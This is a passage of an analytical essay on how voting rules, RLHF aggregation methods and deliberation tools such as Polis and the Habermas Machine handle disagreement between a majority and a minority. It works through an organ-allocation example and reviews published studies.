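Drawing lots again for each case helps the groups but does less for individual patients. Two pairs of patients with the same mix of prospects and waiting times could get opposite decisions on consecutive days. A defender could reply that luck already affects who gets an organ, since a suitable one may turn up this week or next year. Schools in San Francisco also used a lottery to choose between children with equal priority, but that lottery broke ties under an accepted rule, whereas this one would decide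 which rule applied to a patient.

A lottery can also miss a compromise. Suppose the service finds a third allocation rule that gives each group 90% of what it wants. Nobody ranks it first, so random dictatorship never chooses it. The seventy have only a 70% chance of getting what they want and the thirty a 30% chance, so both groups would prefer the compromise. Zeckhauser proved a general version of this problem, which Feffer and colleagues quote: no system of self-interested voting can guarantee a result that is both nondictatorial and Pareto-optimal. (A result is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse.)

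A lottery does not always help a minority either. Nash learning searches for a mixture that Halpern and colleagues identify as a *maximal lottery*. It would give each of the three allocation rules in the cycle a one-third chance, but it would always choose A over B. Random dictatorship helps the thirty because it gives each person an equal chance to decide.

### Max-min and the Nash product

A rule can also aim directly at a fair division. Let $p$ be the share of disputed cases that the minority wins, so that the majority wins $1-p$. If each group's utility is the share it wins, a max-min rule maximises the smaller of the two:

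$$\max_p \min(p,\ 1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The Nash product multiplies the groups' utilities instead. With the groups' sizes as exponents, the rule maximises $p^{0.3}(1-p)^{0.7}$, and setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

$$\frac{0.3}{p} = \frac{0.7}{1-p} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.3$$

Multiplying people's utilities favours more even results than averaging them does. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both answers average 2, but multiplying the utilities of one person from each half gives 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second.

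Both derivations count only disputed cases, and the Nash product's proportional split depends on that choice. The two groups in the organ example agree on about 80% of all cases. If a group's utility also included those, the max-min rule would still divide the disputed cases equally, but the Nash product would give all of them to the group of 70. Because the group of 30 would already get its way in 80% of cases, winning one more would raise the product by less than the loss to the group of 70 would lower it.

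The max-min rule has a different weakness, because it compares one group's utility directly with the other's. If the thirty got only a fifth as much utility from each win as the seventy did, the rule would give them five sixths of the disputed cases. It also ignores the size of each group, so one dissatisfied person could have as much influence as thirty. A very small group with extreme views could dominate if almost nothing satisfied it, or if it pretended that almost nothing did.

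The Nash product takes account of group size, and doubling all of one group's utilities doesn't change the result, so using it doesn't require deciding whether one group's satisfaction is twice another's. It can still take account of which cases each group cares about most. Suppose that half of 1,000 disputed cases involve a patient who has waited more than ten years. The thirty care three times as much about these as about the others, while the seventy care equally about them all. The rule still gives the thirty 300 cases, but all of them come from the 500 they care about most. The thirty get 45% of what is at stake for them, and the majority loses no more cases than before.

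That sensitivity gives people a reason to lie. If the seventy claimed to care almost three times as much about the long-waiting patients as about the others, the thirty would win only about 200 cases. Honest answers would also be hard to collect, because people's choices between pairs reveal little about how strongly they care. Halpern and colleagues mention the time people take to answer as a possible clue.

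### Taking turns

When decisions repeat, a service can give each group its share without a lottery. In a simple version, the seventy receive 0.7 credits and the thirty receive 0.3 before each disputed case. The group with more credits wins the case and loses one credit. If ties go to the seventy, the thirty win the second, sixth and ninth of the first ten cases. After the tenth case, both balances are back at zero and the pattern repeats.

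Taking turns answers much of the objection to chance, since the thirty get exactly 30% of the cases and everybody can check why. But it works only when there are enough cases to share, so it can't help a service that must adopt one permanent policy. The simple version also ignores how strongly people feel about each case, so the thirty may win a trivial dispute and lose a vital one. And similar patients can still get different decisions, now because of their place in the sequence. The angular mean avoids this last problem because its fixed weights treat identical pairs of patients alike.

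The credits also reward false objections. Suppose both groups want patient C to get an organ, but the thirty pretend to oppose it at a time when they have too few credits to win. C gets the organ, as the thirty wanted, and they collect 0.3 of a credit for apparently losing. With one well-timed false objection for each real dispute, they could win 60% of the real disputes. This is an example of the general conflict between proportionality and strategy-proofness that Chandak and colleagues identified.

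### Training a language model to serve its worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies a max-min rule to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers choose the number of groups in advance, here two, but don't need to know which annotators belong to which group. The method assigns each annotator to whichever of two reward models better predicts their choices, refits each reward model to its own annotators, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. It then trains the language model in rounds, each time finding the group that the current answers serve worst and adjusting the model to score higher on that group's reward model.

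The first test used GPT-2, a small early language model, to write film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% wanted positive reviews and a minority of 20% wanted short ones. With a single reward model, GPT-2 learned to write positive reviews but not short ones. With max-min training, it learned to do both. This result is useful, but a short review can easily be positive, so the two groups' preferences barely conflicted.

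The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated annotators with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group was ten times larger, the figures were 71.6% and 42.0%, so the model did worse than chance for the minority.

The researchers then had GPT-4 compare each trained model's answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table shows how often the trained model won, by each group's standards, on three datasets. Group A is the larger group in the column for unequal groups.

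| Dataset and group | Single reward model, groups 10 to 1 | Single reward model, equal groups | Max-min training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, group A | 55.1% | 56.0% | 57.5% |
| First, group B | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| Second, group A | 54.0% | 53.7% | 54.5% |
| Second, group B | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Third, group A | 56.0% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| Third, group B | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

Max-min training improved the minority's results by 10 to 15 percentage points over the model trained on unequal groups. But Chakraborty and colleagues say they trained their two reward models on equal numbers of each group, so the middle column is probably the fairer comparison. In that comparison, group B gained 2 to 8 points. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of that size could easily arise by chance in any one dataset, although max-min training did better for both groups in all three.

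Neither group lost anything in these comparisons, so they show that a pooled reward model can miss chances to please both groups. The comparisons did not test how people would react if a large majority lost half the disputed decisions under a max-min rule.

Max-min training also has practical drawbacks. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine models with less computation, notes that competing objectives can make the training unstable and that using several reward models takes more computing power. Developers must also trust annotators to answer honestly.

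### What honest feedback costs

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that annotators can manipulate both max-min training and a method that maximises a cautious estimate of everyone's total utility. Their example for the second method has two annotators and two answers. Answer A gives each annotator a utility of 0.5, while answer B gives the first annotator 0.75 and the second nothing. If both are honest, A wins by 1 to 0.75. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike the feature that the second wants, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, a single dishonest annotator can destroy almost all the value of the trained model.

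A strategy-proof method would remove the temptation to misreport preferences, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any such method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average utility, where $k$ is the number of people giving feedback. Their proof turns the training problem into a vote and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategy-proof method must either follow one person or choose from a fixed pair of options. The first can go badly if everyone else disagrees with that person, and the second if nobody likes either option.

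Random dictatorship shows how the loss arises. Suppose each of 100 stakeholders has a different favourite rule, worth 1 to that person and 0 to everyone else, and a compromise is worth 0.99 to all of them. The lottery always picks somebody's favourite, so the average utility is 0.01 instead of 0.99. With $k$ stakeholders and no negative utilities, the lottery's expected average utility is at least $1/k$ of the best possible, because each person has a $1/k$ chance of getting their favourite. No strategy-proof method can guarantee more by this measure.

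The usual loss may be much smaller. In the organ example with only two choices, the average stakeholder gets their way in 70% of disputed cases under majority rule and 58% under random dictatorship, where each of the seventy wins 70% of the time and each of the thirty wins 30%.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a method that is only approximately strategy-proof. It fits a preference vector to each person's answers, along with a range of other plausible vectors around it. It then finds every coordinate-wise median those ranges allow and chooses the behaviour with the best result under the least favourable median. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons per person. Four times as many comparisons would halve it, provided each person's questions cover the full range of possible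 behaviour.

The guarantee on quality is less encouraging. Leaving out constants and the effect of poor coverage, the loss in average utility is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

With 100 people and 10 features, the first term is about 0.3. Each person would have to answer about a million comparisons to bring the second term down to the same size. This is only an upper limit, so the method may do much better in practice, but the paper's case for it rests on proofs.

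Those proofs also leave out much of the conflict in the organ example, because they assume the system can set every feature independently, anywhere within a fixed range. A transplant service that could do this would choose patients with both the most life-years to gain and the longest waits. Since the seventy and the thirty value both, they would have nothing to dispute. Groups can still disagree if they want a feature to move in opposite directions, as when some want a chatbot's answers to be more formal and others want them less formal, but then the median follows the majority on each feature.

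The first term in the formula also shrinks only if the median approaches the average as more people take part. In a population that stays split 70 to 30, the median value of a year of waiting stays at 0.5 life-years and the average at 0.76, no matter how many people the service asks.

Other researchers have tried paying people in ways that make honesty worthwhile, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests collecting more detailed answers, modelling groups separately, or using rules that are harder to manipulate than the Borda count, such as those that always elect a Condorcet winner. Such rules could make lying less useful, but the thirty would still lose every direct contest between A and B. Most systems have none of these defences. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning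 in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that methods that adjust each worker's influence over time still largely assume honest answers, although workers may lie to gain influence or money.

### Letting a project choose its rule

*Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) proposes a framework that doesn't commit a project to any of these rules in advance. It first learns how each type of stakeholder would rate every combination of action and outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second model predicts how likely each outcome is. If a surgeon rates a successful transplant at 0.8 and a failed one at 0.1, and the chance of success is 90%, the surgeon's expected rating for the transplant is 0.73.

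The framework then applies several "compromise functions", rules for turning the stakeholders' expected ratings into one decision. These rules can come from fields such as game theory and welfare economics. The project's users choose the metrics for comparing them. The framework tests each rule on held-out data, combines its results on those metrics into one score, and selects the highest-scoring rule.

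Vineis and colleagues tested the framework on two real-world case studies and report that it outperformed purely predictive systems on several metrics. Outperforming them is fairly easy, since a system that only predicts outcomes does not use the stakeholders' ratings. The framework also assumes that people rate honestly, and Vineis and colleagues leave protection against strategic answers to later work.

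As with averaging, the choice of scale affects how much each person counts, so the common scale needs more justification than the paper gives. Vineis and colleagues say that putting every rating between 0 and 1 makes stakeholders comparable "without loss of generality". But a patient who may die without an organ and an administrator who prefers a simpler procedure could both rate their favourite outcome at 1.

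A transplant service can use the framework to see how each rule would perform before making any real decisions, which is clearly better than adopting an average by default. But which rule does best depends on what the service measures. Majority rule will do best on how many stakeholders get their way, and max-min on how often the less successful group wins. A service that wants each group's influence to match its size would prefer taking turns, and one that also cares most about honesty might accept a lottery. Data cannot determine which of these aims should come first, so choosing a rule is a value judgment, and the seventy and the thirty may disagree about it.

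## Deliberation and the search for statements that opposed groups accept

The rules for dividing decisions take people's preferences as given. Discussion might change those preferences before anyone votes, or leave people opposed but clearer about what they disagree on. Another approach, bridging, selects statements or options by the support they get from groups that usually disagree, without trying to change anyone's preferences.

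### Discussion before the vote

*Deliberative democracy and social choice* (Miller, 1992) contrasted democracy as voting that adds up the preferences people already have with democracy as open discussion that leads to an agreed judgement. Social choice theory had made voting look arbitrary and easy to manipulate. Miller argued that deliberative democracy is less exposed to both problems because discussion tends to make people's preferences single-peaked.

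Preferences are single-peaked if the options fit on a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Suppose the transplant service can allocate by life-years alone, by a points system that mixes life-years with waiting time, or by waiting time alone. Forty stakeholders want life-years alone, 30 want the points system and 30 want waiting time alone. The first and last groups both rank the points system second, so it beats life-years by 60 to 40 and waiting time by 70 to 30. With single-peaked preferences, the median person's favourite wins every majority vote, as the median value of a year of waiting did, so no cycle can arise. The preferences in the earlier cycle between life-years, waiting time and sickness were not single-peaked, because each option came last for a third of the stakeholders, and the middle option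 on a line would be nobody's last choice.

The winner is a compromise only if the median person holds a view near the middle. Preferences in the original split are single-peaked even without deliberation, but the median person is one of the seventy, so life-years alone still wins every vote.

*Two Concepts of Agreement* (List, 2002) distinguishes agreement on what to do from "meta-level" agreement on what the choice is about. *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* (Dryzek and List, 2003) argues that discussion could produce meta-level agreement in three steps. First, people have to give reasons that others can follow, so they settle on a common dimension. They then learn where each option lies on it. Finally, each person picks a favourite point and ranks the options by their distance from it. In a debate about energy, for example, participants might come to see the choice as one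 between low cost and clean air. They would learn that coal is cheap and dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still. Someone who cares most about clean air would then rank wind first, gas second and coal last. Someone who cares most about cost would reverse that order, but both would agree that the choice is between cost and clean air.

### What happened in nine deliberative polls

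List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested this idea on nine deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, organisers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing papers, and bring them together for a weekend of small-group discussions and questions to competing experts. They interview the participants again at the end. Participants ranked three to five options on each issue in their poll. The polls covered 13 issues in total, including how Texas should meet its electricity needs and whether Australia should become a republic.

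Real groups almost never fit a line perfectly, so List and colleagues measured how close each group came:

$$S = \frac{m}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of participants and $m$ is the largest number of them whose rankings all fit a single line. The three-way cycle in the organ example has an $S$ of two thirds, the lowest possible value with three options and no ties. Across the 13 issues, $S$ rose by 0.101 on average, from about 0.51 to about 0.61. The size of the increase depended on how much public attention the issue had already received.

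| Prior public attention | Issues | Average $S$ before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (electricity policies, sharing of property taxes) | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Moderate (goals for electricity supply) | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 |
| High (Australian republic, British monarchy, a local airport) | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 |

The levels in the three rows are not directly comparable, because the high-attention issues all had three options and the others had more, and having more options lowers the smallest value $S$ can take. The pattern of changes held after a rough correction for this. List and colleagues had predicted the pattern, reasoning that people have already argued about high-attention issues in everyday life, so a weekend of deliberation adds little.

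List and colleagues also asked whether participants had thought the issue through or copied the positions of politicians they liked. On ten of the issues, they could divide participants by their final scores on factual questions. $S$ rose by 0.147 among the better informed and by 0.052 among the rest, which suggests that learning played a part. A high final score can also reflect prior knowledge, although List and colleagues argue that it is a better guide to learning than the measured gain in score.

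Participants did not come to agree on what to do. List and colleagues measured agreement with an index that is roughly the chance that two randomly chosen participants have the same favourite option. It rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell by 0.046 on average. People did change their minds over the weekend, but in different directions. On eight issues, the option that beat all the others afterwards was not the one that had beaten them before.

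This is decent evidence that deliberation can give a disagreement a clearer structure, but it is narrower than the count of 13 issues suggests. Nine of the issues concerned electricity in Texas, and all nine were among the ten on which deliberation might have been expected to help. Patients, relatives and surgeons have had years to think about organ allocation, though it may seem obscure to the general public, so the service should probably expect a result closer to the bottom row.

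### The price of a common dimension

Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, object that a shared dimension requires people to agree on much more than it appears to. If everyone agreed that only one value mattered, such as productivity, they would all rank the options the same way. For people to disagree, the dimension needs a different value at each end, such as productivity and fairness. Participants must then accept that the two are opposites, so that one option is more productive than another exactly when it is less fair. They must also agree on the facts that determine where each option lies on the dimension.

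The organ example shows how demanding this is. Three allocation rules can be placed on a line from life-years to waiting time, but patients cannot, because one patient may have both a long wait and a good prognosis and another may have neither. A stakeholder who wants the sickest patient to go first has no place on the line, and would have to drop that view or defend it in terms of life-years and waiting time.

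The last step of the argument is also weak. Ottonelli and Porello point out that, on the standard account, a person who accepts the dimension but still ranks the two ends above the middle counts as irrational. Suppose a nurse ranks life-years first, waiting time second, and the points system in the middle last, because patients could never check how the service had calculated their points. She has not made a mistake, because she cares about something the dimension leaves out. A discussion that made her ranking fit the dimension would have dropped her reason instead of resolving the conflict.

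List and colleagues can reply that not everybody has to fit, because a majority vote is usually safe from cycles well before $S$ reaches 1. That is a good defence of voting after discussion, but it is less reassuring for the nurse, who is one of the people who don't fit.

Discussion has had a similar partial effect in the design of an AI system. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes how residents of Montréal judged images of streets to supply training labels for a model that would evaluate streets across the city. They did this first in interviews and individual ratings, and later in small groups. One study had 12 participants and another had 28. Discussion brought the participants closer on some criteria but did not remove all their disagreements. They agreed more about some easily visible qualities than about social ones, such as whether a street is inclusive. Mushkani concludes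 that a city should record the remaining disagreement instead of treating it as noise in the labels.

### How bridging scores a statement

Bridging requires less of participants, because they do not have to change their minds or adopt a common dimension. Its best-known tool is Polis, open-source software for large online consultations. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements by others. They cannot reply to one another, which prevents most quarrels but also rules out much of what Miller meant by discussion.

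Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software turns the votes into a measure of common ground. It places people with similar voting records close together on a map and divides the map into clusters, which become the opinion groups. For each statement, it estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree, then multiplies the estimates:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{g} \frac{\text{agreements in group } g + 1}{\text{votes in group } g + 2}$$

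The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate towards one half when a group has cast few votes, so a single supporter does not count as unanimous support. Because the formula multiplies the groups' estimates, a statement that one group rejects gets a low score however popular it is with the others.

Suppose all 100 stakeholders vote on four statements, and the software correctly separates the seventy from the thirty.

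| Statement | Agree, of the seventy | Agree, of the thirty | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service should respect long waits and should not waste organs | 66 | 28 | 94% | 0.84 |
| A patient who has waited more than ten years should go first | 42 | 24 | 66% | 0.47 |
| Life-years should come first | 67 | 2 | 69% | 0.09 |
| Waiting time should come first | 3 | 29 | 32% | 0.05 |

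For the second statement, the estimates are 43/72 (0.60) and 25/32 (0.78), and their product is 0.47. This is far above the score for "Life-years should come first", although three more people agree with that statement. The method is attractive to a minority because the thirty can defeat a statement by rejecting it, which they could not do under a majority vote.

That protection depends on how the software draws the groups. If the consultation also covered computers in hospitals, the clusters might form around trust in technology, with 35 of the seventy and 15 of the thirty in each. "Life-years should come first" would then have the support of about 69% of both clusters and score 0.47, while the ten-year rule would score 0.43. The statement that divides people over organs would appear to have more support across groups, even though nobody's vote on organs had changed. Group size also has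 little effect on the score, so a cluster of ten people could block a statement as effectively as the thirty can, which may or may not be fair depending on who the ten are.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of written principles that a model uses to evaluate its own answers. In 2023, Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked the public to write one, as Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI*. About 1,000 American adults used Polis to submit 1,127 proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals.

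Polis found two opinion groups, which agreed on most statements. The researchers kept the statements with high scores across both groups, merged duplicates, and reworded the results as instructions for comparing answers. They then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias.

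Two of the statements that failed for lack of support across the groups contradict each other. One was that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights and preferences, and the other was that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The public constitution therefore has no principle that ranks these two values. The model still has to answer a user who asks whether to defy a quarantine order, and its answer will depend on its earlier training and on what the other principles imply.

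None of the tests measured how the model treats questions that divided the two groups, so the good results do not bear on this omission. They do show that a developer can train a capable model on principles from the public. That was an achievement for a first attempt, since it was not obvious that a thousand strangers would produce anything usable.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) presents a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to write statements of a group's common ground. The system is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question of public policy. The model drafts several possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted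 rankings to pick a winner. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the system drafts revisions in response, leading to a final statement.

The studies involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The mediators were other participants with a financial incentive to do well, so the comparison is weak evidence about professional mediators. After the process, group members' views had often moved closer together. The researchers repeated the study as a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample and got similar results.

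A dissenting view is more likely to be kept here than in a Polis consultation, where it is lost if the statement expressing it is rejected, because it can be included in the final text. Tessler and colleagues found that successful statements included dissenters' points while respecting the majority's position. But a statement can include a point without changing the decision. In the organ example, a good final statement might read: "Most of us would put life-years first, though we recognise that a long wait gives a patient a serious claim." All 100 stakeholders could endorse that as a fair account of their discussion, but patient A would still get the organ every time.

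The voting rule does not protect the thirty either. The system uses the Schulze method, which picks the option that beats every other option head to head, if one exists. When a majority and a minority want different statements, the majority's wins. Any protection the minority gets comes from how the statements are drafted and from the majority's willingness to prefer a generous draft.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

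OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The company's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared that document with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants did not read the document. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers. For each prompt, they ranked four responses and explained their choice. OpenAI had generated three of the four to represent different opinions about the best answer.

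A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Average agreement of 80% could mean that every participant disagrees with the document on one comparison in five, or that a fifth of the participants disagree with it on nearly everything. In the first case, the disagreement would be mild and perhaps mostly noise. The average doesn't distinguish between the two cases, but the difference would matter a lot to OpenAI if it wanted to know whose preferences the document fails to reflect.

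Where participants' views differed from the document, researchers and an automated system drafted changes, and OpenAI's internal review decided which to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a firm that sells AI services, describes one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it did not. The adopted change clarifies that a model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, party or politician, as long as it does not exploit the characteristics of particular people to manipulate them. Many participants also wanted more political content tailored to individuals, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of targeting people on a large scale. A large share wanted erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI had no objection to in principle but postponed until it had better safeguards.

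OpenAI had reasons for both decisions that participants could not easily have weighed. People judged responses one at a time, and OpenAI notes that someone who approved of a single persuasive message had not been asked about millions of them. But the proposals failed despite substantial support, so the survey was only advisory.

The company focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research, though it acknowledged that no single default would satisfy everyone on some questions. It also never asked participants whether the final proposals expressed what they had meant.

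### CoVal's two versions

The same survey produced a second dataset that preserves much more of the disagreement among participants. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes the criteria participants used to judge the responses. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). They could also add their own criteria, which only the person who wrote them rated. After removing unclear or irrelevant entries, the researchers had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

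The CoVal criteria come in two versions. CoVal-full contains all the usable criteria, including those that contradict each other. CoVal-core keeps up to four criteria per prompt, chosen for high average ratings and compatibility with one another. A language model did much of the merging and selecting, with human review.

One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, some criteria call for only economics, without moral or religious commentary, while others call for the Islamic context or the drawbacks for women. The core version has four criteria, which call for a neutral tone, cited economic advantages, a mention of how polygyny affects gender equality, and simple analogies. The disagreement about religion no longer appears. Including gender equality goes against those who wanted only economics, but the four criteria don't show that anyone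 objected.

Another prompt comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants' criteria included stating a clear moral objection and keeping a neutral, non-judgmental tone. Both had positive average ratings, but neither is in the core version, which asks the model to warn about the law, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women in leadership and not encourage job advertisements aimed only at men. A model could satisfy all four in a tone of moral outrage or professional detachment, so the core version leaves the participants' disagreement about tone unresolved.

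Choosing criteria by average rating also differs from bridging, though both produce a short list without contradictions. Suppose 70 people rate one criterion at 9 and 30 rate it at −9, while all 100 rate a second criterion at 3. The divisive criterion averages 3.6, so it ranks above the one everybody mildly wants. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives in their sample.

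They tested the criteria in a second study, in which 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. When two responses had different CoVal scores, participants preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched a ranking averaged across participants on about three quarters of comparisons. The full and core versions performed almost identically.

This is only weak evidence that a developer loses little by dropping the conflicting criteria, because the three responses to each prompt were the crowd's favourite from the first study and two rewrites of it, so they probably had much the same stance. Measuring what the core version loses would require comparing responses that differ on the points it omits. The first study came closer to this, because its four responses represented different views. There, the full version matched the crowd's ranking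 on 61% of comparisons and the core version on 58%. That gap is small, and the figures come from the people who had written the criteria.

Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that participants' views were sometimes irreconcilable, and that any single score then amounts to one particular compromise. In such cases, they recommend using the data to find out which criteria divide people, and reporting results for different subgroups or weightings. They published the full version, so anyone can do this.

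### From a statement to a case

The top statement in the organ consultation, that the service should respect long waits and not waste organs, had 94% support. But a surgeon cannot use it to choose between patients A and B. The seventy will say that giving the organ to B wastes six years of life, the thirty will say that giving it to A ignores four extra years of waiting, and both can cite the statement. Both groups accepted it because it left out how much weight each aim should get and each group assumed its own weights, so they still disagree when someone has to choose a patient.

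More specific statements can fail in another way, because people who agree on a rule may disagree about applying it. The ten-year rule had the support of 42 of the seventy. If patient A would gain 12 life-years and has waited 1 year, and patient B would gain 6 and has waited 11, the rule gives the organ to B. But by the seventy's usual weights, A scores 12.5 and B scores 11.5. Some of the 42 will keep to the rule in this case and others will want to abandon it, and we can't tell from their votes on the statement who would do which. The 412 Food Rescue employee faced a similar conflict between her written rule and her paired choices.

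OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) recognises the problem in the company's own drafting. It says that "Be honest" is a good value but not a complete decision procedure, and that the Model Spec should "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language". The Model Spec therefore tries to identify where its rules conflict. For instance, a rule against lying can conflict with a rule about warmth when a user hopes for a kind word, and the Model Spec resolves this conflict against white lies. Participants in a Polis consultation do not have to choose between honesty and warmth, because they vote on each separately and can agree to both.

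One remedy is to start from cases, as the OpenAI survey and CoVal both did. When people rank actual responses, vague wording can't conceal their disagreements. But somebody then has to infer a general rule from the rankings, and different rules may fit them equally well. Showing participants the inferred rule together with a few new cases it would decide would test both the rule and its application. People who liked the rule but hated its results could say so before it took effect. None of the four exercises did this.

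### What selecting for agreement leaves undecided

Polis gives a low score to any statement that one group rejects, so the most divisive statements rank lowest by design. This is fine for a consultation meant only to find what people share, but it is a problem when a developer uses the accepted statements as a complete guide to a system's behaviour, because the system will still meet the cases that the rejected statements were about. A chatbot asked about quarantine has to take a position or set out several, and a transplant service has to give the organ to somebody. A programmer, a default setting or the model's earlier training then determines the outcome, while the list of agreed principles makes it look as though the public decided. Agonists, who regard lasting conflict as a normal part of politics, would say this hides whose view prevailed.

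Partial agreement is still worth having. The seventy and the thirty agree about most pairs of patients, which a service that focused on their dispute might never notice. Statements that both sides support let the service settle those cases at once and rule out options that everyone dislikes. They can also preserve something the minority would otherwise lose. If the 42 members of the majority who accepted the ten-year rule stand by it, patients with very long waits will go first. OpenAI reports that its own staff often reached real consensus once they had written down the trade-offs precisely enough to see what they disagreed about. Employees of one company have more in common than the public does, but any group can use the same method of stating its disagreement more precisely.

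The defence is convincing as long as the project states where the agreement ends. The organ service could adopt the ten-year rule, publish the two statements that split the groups, with the votes for each, and name the person or committee that will decide the remaining cases. This would take little extra work, since Polis has already counted the votes. The thirty would then know that those cases are still open and whom to ask about them, though not whether they will win any.

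## Systems that keep the disagreement in their output

A list of agreed statements leaves out the questions that divide people most. Other designs try to keep those disagreements in the output, which may be a verdict labelled with who holds it, an answer that sets out several views, or a separate agreement for each group.

### Choosing a jury

Websites use classifiers to find abusive comments, although people often disagree about which comments are abusive. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) used a dataset of 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. When they reduced the ratings to "toxic" or "not toxic", annotators disagreed 35.9% of the time. A standard classifier trained on such data mostly learns the majority's view. Their alternative makes whoever deploys the classifier choose whose judgement it should follow.

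A model first learns to predict how each of the 17,280 annotators would rate a new comment, using the comment's text, the annotator's past ratings and the groups the annotator belongs to. The person deploying the classifier then describes the juror they want in each of 12 seats, such as a Black woman or a conservative. For each comment, the program draws many juries that fit these descriptions and predicts every juror's rating. It averages the ratings within each jury, or takes a majority vote if the question is yes or no, and adopts the result of the median jury. It also reports how many juries would have decided differently.

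On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. A version given only the annotators' groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and could analyse 16 of them. Compared with the dataset's annotators, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. Their verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 14% of comments. Some of that difference may come from using a more accurate model rather than from changing the jurors, because the comparison did both.

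In the organ example, a jury with eight supporters of life-years and four of waiting time would choose patient A over patient B. The software can also search for the smallest change in membership that would reverse a verdict, which here is three seats. The service can use this to see how much the verdict depends on its choice of jury. But the four jurors have no more effect on the result than the thirty stakeholders had. If jurors were drawn at random from all 100 stakeholders, a single jury would have a majority for waiting time only about 3% of the time, and taking the median of many juries would remove even that chance.

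Gordon and colleagues suggest changing the jury to suit the case, for instance by seating more women when a comment concerns women's issues. This makes sense when a comment targets one group, but it gives less guidance on who should receive an organ, because the two patients most affected want opposite verdicts.

### Three forms of pluralism

A language model can express disagreement more fully than a classifier because it can describe several views in one answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to reflect diverse values. The table applies each to a chatbot asked whether A or B should get the organ.

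| Form | What the model does | Its answer about A and B | What someone must decide first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Sets out all the reasonable answers | The case for A and the case for B | Which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable pluralism | Answers from a chosen point of view | The case for B, if the user asks it to put waiting time first | Which points of view to allow |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time | Which population to match |

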